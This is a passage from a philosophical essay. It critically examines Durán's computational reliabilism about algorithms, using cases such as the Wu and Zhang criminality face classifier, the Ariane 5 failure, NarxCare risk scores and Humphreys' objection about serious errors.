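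Durán compares the indicators to the grounds for trusting a microscope, which include the laws of optics, the skill of the observer and the judgement of other scientists. Eamon Duede has argued that we can't justify belief in the reliability of deep learning the way we justify belief in the reliability of instruments or human experts. The microscope comparison does seem weakest for neural networks. Optics explains why a microscope works and when its image will be distorted, whereas nobody has a comparable theory of what a large network has learned. Tests can still show that the network works well, but they give less guidance about new kinds of cases.

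### Reliable over which cases?

In 2018 Durán and Formanek left open whether reliability is a matter of long-run frequency or of propensity. Durán now prefers propensity. On this view, an algorithm is reliable if it would usually give true outputs over an appropriate range of cases, whether or not those cases ever occur. A new climate model can therefore count as reliable even though it has no record of forecasts for the next century. But Durán doesn't say how to decide which range is appropriate.

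Stefan Buijsman has raised this question as a challenge to process reliabilism in general. An AI system is typically reliable for a limited range of inputs but unreliable over all possible inputs, so a reliabilist who counts every possible input would have to deny that users are ever justified in believing its outputs. Buijsman proposes counting only inputs similar to the actual one, and restricting the range further by the content of the belief in question.

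Durán's main test case shows why the content matters. In *Responses to Critiques on Machine Learning of Criminality Perceptions*, Wu and Zhang (2016) defend a program that they had trained to tell criminals from non-criminals by their faces. They used 1,856 photographs of Chinese men, nearly half of whom had criminal convictions. Durán reports that the program's AUC was 0.9540. AUC measures ranking, so this value means that the program would score a random criminal above a random non-criminal about 95 per cent of the time. Durán takes it to mean that the program was right about 95 per cent of the time, but it classified 89.51 per cent of the photographs correctly, according to a passage from Wu and Zhang quoted in *The Criminality From Face Illusion* (2020).

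Even that figure can mislead. Wu and Zhang put the program's true positive rate at 89 per cent and its false positive rate at 7 per cent, and the crime rate in China at 0.36 per cent. Bayes' theorem then gives the probability that a man is a criminal if the program flags him:

(0.89 × 0.0036) / (0.89 × 0.0036 + 0.07 × 0.9964) ≈ 0.044.

Among 100,000 men, the program would flag about 320 of the 360 criminals and about 6,975 of the others. It would classify about 93 per cent of all the men correctly, which meets the requirement in Durán's definition that outputs be true "most of the time", but more than 95 per cent of the men it flagged would be innocent. The definition gives the wrong result here unless one measures reliability separately for the belief that a man is a criminal, as Buijsman's proposal would allow.

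### Does the face classifier count against transparency?

There is also good reason to doubt that the program could distinguish criminals at all. Wu and Zhang say the criminals' photographs were government-issued, while most of the others came from the websites of organisations such as estate agencies and law firms. They cropped the pictures to the face, but they couldn't control for social class, and some critics thought the non-criminals were smiling slightly. *The Criminality From Face Illusion* attributes the high accuracy in such studies to differences like these between the two sets of images.

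Wu and Zhang tried to rule out a spurious result by labelling the photographs at random and retraining the program, which then did no better than chance. This is evidence that the program had not simply memorised its data. But the test couldn't rule out that the result came from a difference in how the two sets of photographs were made, because random labels would also break the link between that difference and criminality.

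In his lecture slides *Hacia una epistemología de algoritmos*, Durán applies all three types of indicator to the program. He questions its validation and the quality of its data. He objects that it treats "criminal" as a fixed category, detached from research on the psychology and social causes of crime. Under the third type, he objects that it ignores values such as the presumption of innocence. That is a good reason not to use the program in court, but it doesn't affect how often the program is right. The problems with the photographs, which belong to the first type, are enough to undermine the accuracy figure.

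Durán also uses the program to illustrate a failing of transparency. Wu and Zhang defend their outputs by citing the program's accuracy, and Durán calls it circular to justify an output by the functions that computed it. But people can measure a program's accuracy by comparing its outputs with the correct labels, without looking inside it. Durán himself counts high accuracy as a sign of technical performance. Wu and Zhang's defence is therefore closer to a poor use of reliabilism than to an appeal to transparency.

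Looking inside the program might well have exposed the flaw. If the program relied on the corners of the mouth, a researcher could have asked whether it was detecting smiles. The critics became suspicious when they looked at the typical faces that Wu and Zhang had extracted from each group. Durán concedes in a footnote that a supporter of explanation methods could argue this way, and says he doesn't mean the example to settle which approach is better. The pneumonia case also supports looking inside. Rich Caruana's team noticed the pattern about asthma because some of their models were simple enough for people to read.

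Durán and Karin Jongsma argued in 2021 that the reliability of medical AI can justify belief in its results without transparency, though doctors still have to decide whether to act on them. In a reply that year, Abhishek Mishra welcomed the reliabilist approach but objected that they conflate different kinds of opacity and so underestimate some methods of making algorithms transparent. His objection seems right, because a method that can't show every step may still show that a program relies on the wrong feature.

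Oh (2024) goes further in *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability*, using Durán's three types of indicator to defend methods that explain an output after the fact. On this view, scientists can trust an explanation method if it has proved reliable, even if it only approximates the algorithm. But Oh cites a proof that some popular methods can do no better than random guessing when people use them to infer how a network behaves.

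In his slides, Durán also mentions the objection that transparency leads to a regress, since it often relies on a second algorithm to explain the first. Computational reliabilism also has a regress, so the objection gives no reason to prefer either one.

### Is the view still externalist?

In the theory of knowledge, externalism is the view that what justifies a belief need not be available to the believer. Goldman's process reliabilism is externalist in this sense. Durán calls computational reliabilism externalist mainly because its indicators lie outside the algorithm, which is a different idea. Reasons can lie outside the algorithm and still be available to the believer, as when a doctor trusts an algorithm's diagnosis because of published clinical tests.

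Schmidt and Blatt (2026), in *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results*, call computational reliabilism a hybrid because it has both an external and an internal condition. The process must in fact be reliable, and users must give reasons for thinking it is. This fairly describes the 2018 version, but the 2026 definition requires only that the system be reliable and that people have followed the indicators. Taken literally, the newer definition is also externalist in Goldman's sense, but then it no longer explains why a user should care about the indicators.

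Schmidt and Blatt also argue that reliability depends on the user. They describe a rescue robot that might display "door, 100%". A novice may take this as certain, while a developer who knows the system's limits will be more careful. The same output can therefore lead to a reliable belief in one person and an unreliable one in another. They add that the required rate of true beliefs should rise with the moral stakes.

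Few users could assess such a robot themselves, so if each needed their own reasons for trusting every method behind it, hardly any would be justified in believing what it displays. Schmidt and Blatt therefore want independent certifiers to test the machine and its users' training. The certifiers would need some information about the system's inner workings. Schmidt and Blatt take this point from Ramón Alvarado, who argues that people need such information to get an idea of "the sources and the nature of possible errors". A police officer could then rely on the certifier's word, much as a patient relies on a doctor's, without being able to repeat the tests.

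## Can one grave error show that a reliable system was not reliable?

Process reliabilists judge a process's mistakes only by how many there are. Humphreys objected in his 2020 lecture, *Neural nets: Why reliabilism is an inappropriate epistemology for them*, that their gravity also matters. Durán's 2025 article replies to the lecture and quotes from it. As Durán reports the argument, a single mistake can be a good reason to stop counting an algorithm as reliable, even if it is too rare to change the algorithm's success rate. Humphreys called such a mistake a "statistically insignificant but serious error".

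A grave error may barely change a program's success rate. Suppose a program that matches suspects' photographs against a database has been right 9,990 times in 10,000, or 99.90 per cent of the time. Its ten mistakes were harmless, because each was a missed match that a clerk then found by hand. On the next comparison it wrongly matches an innocent woman, and the police arrest her. Its success rate is now 9,990 in 10,001, or 99.89 per cent. Anyone who called it reliable because of its success rate before the arrest has to call it reliable afterwards.

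Durán uses a similar case from forensic science. He notes that experts usually have a safeguard because courts also consider other evidence, such as DNA. The problem becomes pressing when there is no DNA and the court relies mostly on the algorithm's output.

### What makes an error grave?

Despite the lecture's title, Durán describes Humphreys as a reliabilist who measures reliability by the frequency of correct outputs. The definition Durán quotes from the lecture fits this description. An instrument provides a basis for knowing a fact if its output accurately represents that fact (or another that entails it) and comes from a reliable process, meaning one with a high proportion of accurate outputs. But if reliability is just a high proportion of accurate outputs, an error that barely changes the proportion can't make a process unreliable.

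So Humphreys must either have meant something more by reliability or have thought that reliability isn't enough for knowledge. The second reading fits the title better, and it also fits his remark that serious errors can undermine the belief that an agent "truly knows what they are talking about". Durán adopts the first reading and tries to show when people may still call an algorithm reliable after a grave error.

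Humphreys gave no test for telling a serious error from an ordinary one. Durán leaves this to the relevant community and adds that serious errors need not be defined in moral or political terms. Yet the wrongful arrest seems grave mainly because of what happens to the woman. If the matcher confused her with her identical twin, the consequences would be just as bad, but the mistake would show little about how well the program recognises other faces. In an example that Durán takes from Marco Tulio Ribeiro and colleagues, a program labels a husky as a wolf because there is snow in the picture. This error harms nobody, but it shows that the program has been relying on the background, so many of its correct answers were lucky.

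Harm matters when people decide what to do with an output. Smart, James and colleagues (2020) argue in *Why Reliabilism Is Not Enough* that people in some high-stakes fields also need a moral justification, which reliabilism doesn't provide. The police might lack one for an arrest, however reliable the matcher is. As an objection to reliabilism about knowledge, Humphreys' argument is stronger when it relies on errors like the one about the husky, which cast doubt on how the system reached its other answers.

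### The first flight of Ariane 5

Durán also discusses a real case, the European rocket Ariane 5, which broke up on its first flight on 4 June 1996. According to the Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996), the fault was in the inertial reference system. This system measured the rocket's orientation and movement and sent the data to the main computer, which steered by swivelling the engine nozzles. The rocket carried two of these systems with identical hardware and software, one active and one running as a backup.

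The units were almost the same as those on Ariane 4. Part of their software aligned the sensors before launch. It had no use after liftoff, but it kept running for about 40 seconds of flight because this let Ariane 4 restart an interrupted countdown quickly. During that time it calculated a number related to the rocket's horizontal velocity and converted it from a 64-bit floating-point format, which can represent very large values, to a 16-bit signed integer, which cannot exceed 32,767. Ariane 5 built up horizontal velocity five times faster than Ariane 4, and the number became too large to convert.

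Engineers had identified seven variables that might cause such an error and protected four of them. They left this one unprotected because they wanted to limit the load on the processor and believed its value would stay within safe limits. The specification required a unit to shut down after any error of this kind. The backup shut down first, and the active unit did so about 0.05 seconds later. The active unit then sent diagnostic data, which the main computer treated as flight data. The computer swivelled the nozzles to correct a deviation that hadn't happened, and the rocket veered so sharply that it broke up.

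Durán argues that the system had worked on Ariane 4 and in all the testing for Ariane 5, so a reliabilist who goes by frequency would have to treat the crash as one insignificant failure. But the Inquiry Board found that nobody had tested the unit on Ariane 5's trajectory. When engineers simulated complete flights, they replaced both units with software models. The good record came from a different rocket, and the only flight on Ariane 5's own trajectory had failed. If one counts only flights on that trajectory, the error was not too rare to affect the success rate. On the propensity view that Durán now prefers, the unit had never been reliable for Ariane 5, and the crash revealed an existing defect.

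### Tracing an error to an indicator

The 2025 reply begins with the computer scientist Judea Pearl, who wrote that deep learning usually gives the right results, but when it doesn't, you can't tell whether the fault is in the program, the method, or a changed environment. Durán turns this into three classes of error. Program errors are miscalculations, such as rounding errors or numbers too large for their format. Method errors come from a technique or concept that doesn't suit the task. Environmental errors occur when circumstances change and an algorithm that used to work no longer does.

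Durán connects these classes with the three types of reliability indicator. Program errors concern technical performance, and method errors concern scientific practice. Environmental errors may concern technical performance or the social construction of reliability. For Durán, a grave error arises when an indicator is inadequate, incorrect or missing. An inadequate indicator supports reliability only in limited circumstances, while an incorrect one is the wrong basis for it. If an indicator is missing, nobody has checked something that matters. People who know which indicator failed can address that failure instead of giving up on the algorithm.

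However, Pearl complained that people can't tell which kind of error they face, and the reply works only if they can. The classification isn't obvious even for Ariane 5, where engineers could read the code. Durán counts the failure as a program error, but the program was doing what it had always done, in a rocket that flew differently. A reviewer also pointed out that bad indicators can cause ordinary errors. Durán agrees in principle, so his account explains why algorithms go wrong, but not what is special about grave errors.

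### Running the algorithm again

The first remedy deals with random errors, such as those caused by a cosmic ray flipping a digit in a computer's memory. Durán calls these "epistemic bad luck" and compares them to a wrong answer from a student who generally understands the subject. To rule out bad luck, researchers run the algorithm at least twice under similar conditions. If the same grave error appears in independent runs, it is almost certainly systematic. If a random fault spoiled one run in a million, it would spoil both runs in only one of every trillion independent pairs, and seldom in the same way.

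An error that doesn't recur may still be systematic, though. Durán's list of random errors includes race conditions, in which the result depends on which of two simultaneous operations finishes first. These faults may appear only occasionally, but they are design mistakes. The radiation machine Therac-25 had one that appeared only when an operator edited the settings quickly.

The reviewer also objected that we can't always run a system again, as with a rocket launch. Durán replies that such cases involve an incorrect indicator and so need a different remedy. Here he concedes more than he needs to, because engineers could repeat the computation even though they couldn't repeat the launch. The Inquiry Board reports that simulations with the flight's actual trajectory data reproduced the failure. The flight itself came close to including a second run, since two separate units with the same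 software failed in the same way.

Ariane 5 also shows why it is dangerous to presume that an error was bad luck. According to the Inquiry Board, the rocket's developers were used to guarding only against random hardware faults, so they made a unit shut down after an error and relied on an identical backup. This works if the first unit fails by chance, but not if both units share a software fault. The Board favoured presuming that software is faulty until the best available methods show it to be correct.

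### Masked faces and better indicators

The other three remedies are for systematic errors. When an indicator is inadequate, Durán proposes counting it in a new setting only if the methods and standards behind it are also reliable there. Suppose a face matcher measures the distances between the eyes, nose, mouth and jaw. Its good results before the COVID-19 pandemic give little reason to trust it at a border where travellers wear surgical masks. Durán thinks officials should suspend their judgement that it is reliable, but need not revoke it, just as people who can't trust their eyes to recognise a barn in fog can still trust them on a clear day. Officials can trust the matcher again when travellers stop wearing masks, or when developers add a method that works on masked faces.

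This works well when people can recognise the new conditions in advance, but it is less convincing if they add a condition only after a mistake. Anyone could defend any system by saying that it is reliable except in cases like the one it just got wrong. People could prevent this by stating the limits before they use the system. The Inquiry Board wanted to make such a declaration mandatory for every mission-critical device, and thought that it would have exposed the mismatch with Ariane 5's trajectory.

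For incorrect indicators, Durán proposes an "anti-defeat clause", under which a person may keep relying on an indicator unless they have access to another that would make them give up their belief in the output. In the example of Wu and Zhang's face classifier, someone who relies on measurements of facial features should stop if they have access to an indicator based on social, psychological or economic theories of crime. Taken literally, the clause doesn't require the new indicator to be better, so even a coin toss that contradicted the output might qualify. Durán's explanation adds that the new indicator must account better for the algorithm's reliability.

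The clause would have been useful before Ariane 5 flew. Engineers could have tested the unit on the new trajectory, but the project's partners had agreed to leave the trajectory data out of the unit's specification. By Durán's standard, they shouldn't have relied on the record from Ariane 4. But the clause doesn't help until somebody thinks of a better indicator, because people are allowed to keep their belief until then, however unreliable the system is.

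All the remedies are limited in a similar way, because they don't improve the algorithm itself. Durán says the article is mainly about our attitude towards an algorithm's reliability, and the Spanish slides equate safeguarding reliability with not having to revoke it. Suspending judgement about a face matcher, for example, doesn't make it better at recognising people in masks. After the crash, by contrast, the European Space Agency set out to change the system. ESA's *Ariane 501* (1996) lists corrections such as switching off the alignment software after lift-off and simulating real trajectories on the unit's electronics.

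The difference matters because, on Durán's own definition, a person is justified in believing an output only if the system really is reliable. Somebody could follow all the advice and still lack justification. The remedies can at most show when it is reasonable to think that a system is reliable.

### Finding the fault from outside

People have to find out which indicator failed before they can replace it. Sometimes they can do this without looking inside the algorithm, for instance by comparing a matcher's error rates for masked and unmasked faces. This is harder in the husky case, which Ribeiro and colleagues used to demonstrate LIME, a method that identifies which parts of an input influenced an output. LIME showed that the program relied on snow. Testing the program on huskies photographed on grass could also have exposed the problem, but only if somebody already suspected the snow.

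The Ariane 5 Inquiry Board thought that a ground test with simulated signals would have exposed the fault in advance, without anyone reading the code. To establish the cause afterwards, it used simulations, the source code and the memory of the recovered units. None of this required anyone to survey every step of the computation, so essential opacity need not prevent such a diagnosis. But computational reliabilism will often need some of the knowledge of a system's inner workings that Durán associates with transparency.

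### The patient with the sick pets

The last remedy is for missing indicators. Durán's example is NarxCare, a commercial program that scores patients' risk of misusing prescription drugs. In July 2020, a hospital discharged a woman named Kathryn while she was still unwell, after telling her that some of the risk scores in her chart were high. Durán attributes the error to drugs that vets had prescribed for her pets. The records listed these drugs under her name, and no indicator took account of this.

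Wired's *The Pain Was Unbearable. So Why Did Doctors Turn Her Away?* (2021) presents the pets as Kathryn's own explanation of what might have gone wrong. Outsiders can't easily check that explanation because, as *Dosing Discrimination* points out, such scores come from proprietary algorithms.

There is also reason to doubt Durán's claim that NarxCare was surely reliable in all other cases. *Algorithmic Opacity in Opioid Risk Scoring* applied the program's technical specifications to prescription records and insurance claims. Precision, the share of flagged patients who were flagged correctly, was between 0.01 and 0.32, compared with a reported benchmark of 0.75. If the commercial program performs similarly, Kathryn's score was not a rare error.

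Durán proposes to "supercharge" the social indicators, so that debate in the relevant community can take precedence over the other indicators. In the slides, he describes this as a power of veto. The community can reject an output that the other indicators support, but it can also restore confidence in an algorithm. According to Durán, it could confirm that NarxCare is reliable despite the error, for instance after doctors cross-check Kathryn's medical history.

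Checking her history would correct one patient's score, but it wouldn't show how often the other scores are wrong. Durán acknowledges that checking every output would defeat the purpose of using the program, and recommends checking only critical cases, such as when it flags someone as a drug shopper. Patients whom it wrongly scores as low-risk would then go unchecked.

If a community can declare an algorithm reliable after a grave error, the algorithm's supporters may never have to admit that they were wrong. In *Are Controversies in Statistics Relevant for Responsible AI/ML?* (2025), the philosopher Deborah Mayo argues that a claim lacks warrant if people have done little or nothing to detect its flaws. By this standard, the community's verdict should count only if it rests on a test that the algorithm could have failed, and a vote would not be enough. For example, doctors could assess a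 large sample of patients without seeing the algorithm's scores, and then compare their assessments with the scores. Durán's forensic example supports the same requirement, because he describes the US rules on expert testimony as demanding a refutable scientific basis and known error rates.

### Does Humphreys ask too much?

Durán ends the article by objecting that Humphreys expects more than any theory of justification can deliver. Errors are inevitable and some will be grave, so if one grave error were always enough to make a system unreliable, few systems would stay reliable for long. Durán also thinks that grave errors are a problem for every theory of justification, not just reliabilism. The Ariane 5 failure supports this, because its engineers could read the code and had considered the conversion that failed, but reasoned wrongly about it.

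The counter-charge also relies on a medical case. Early in the pandemic, researchers used BenevolentAI to look for existing drugs that might treat COVID-19. As Durán describes it, the system links data about diseases, genes and drugs in a graph. It identified baricitinib, a rheumatoid arthritis drug that inhibits a protein associated with the virus's entry into cells. The drug proved highly effective against the symptoms, but Favalli and colleagues warned that it could also weaken the body's antiviral defences and expose patients with poor immunity to other infections, such as herpes. Durán argues that BenevolentAI remains reliable for all other patients, so we should still count it as reliable.

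This was probably not an error. The output was that baricitinib might help against COVID-19, which was true and didn't imply that the drug was safe for everyone. Similarly, an allergy to penicillin doesn't refute the claim that penicillin cures infections. So the case doesn't show that a system can make a grave error and still be reliable.

Humphreys' demand is also more modest in the words Durán quotes than in Durán's summary of them. In the quoted words, Humphreys says that an agent's success "needs to be balanced with the severity of the errors", and that serious errors can undermine a claim to knowledge. Neither claim requires certainty.

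A reliabilist could do the balancing by counting grave errors separately. Suppose the developers of the invented face matcher had said it would name an innocent person no more than once in a million comparisons. If that were true, the chance of even one such error in 10,001 comparisons would be at most about 1 per cent. The wrongful arrest barely changes the overall success rate, but it is strong evidence against the developers' claim. One grave error can therefore show that a system was less reliable than people thought, at least in the respect that matters most. This approach works only if somebody has said in advance how rare that kind of error should be.

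Durán admits that the four remedies probably won't cover every case. According to the slides, it is also unclear how much weight each indicator should have and what people should do when indicators conflict, and a few indicators might be enough to decide the verdict on an algorithm. Durán calls the community's power to override the other indicators a partial return to a human-centred theory of knowledge, which he considers consistent with Humphreys' hybrid scenario. Computational reliabilism therefore relies on human judgement in the critical cases where the other indicators have failed.
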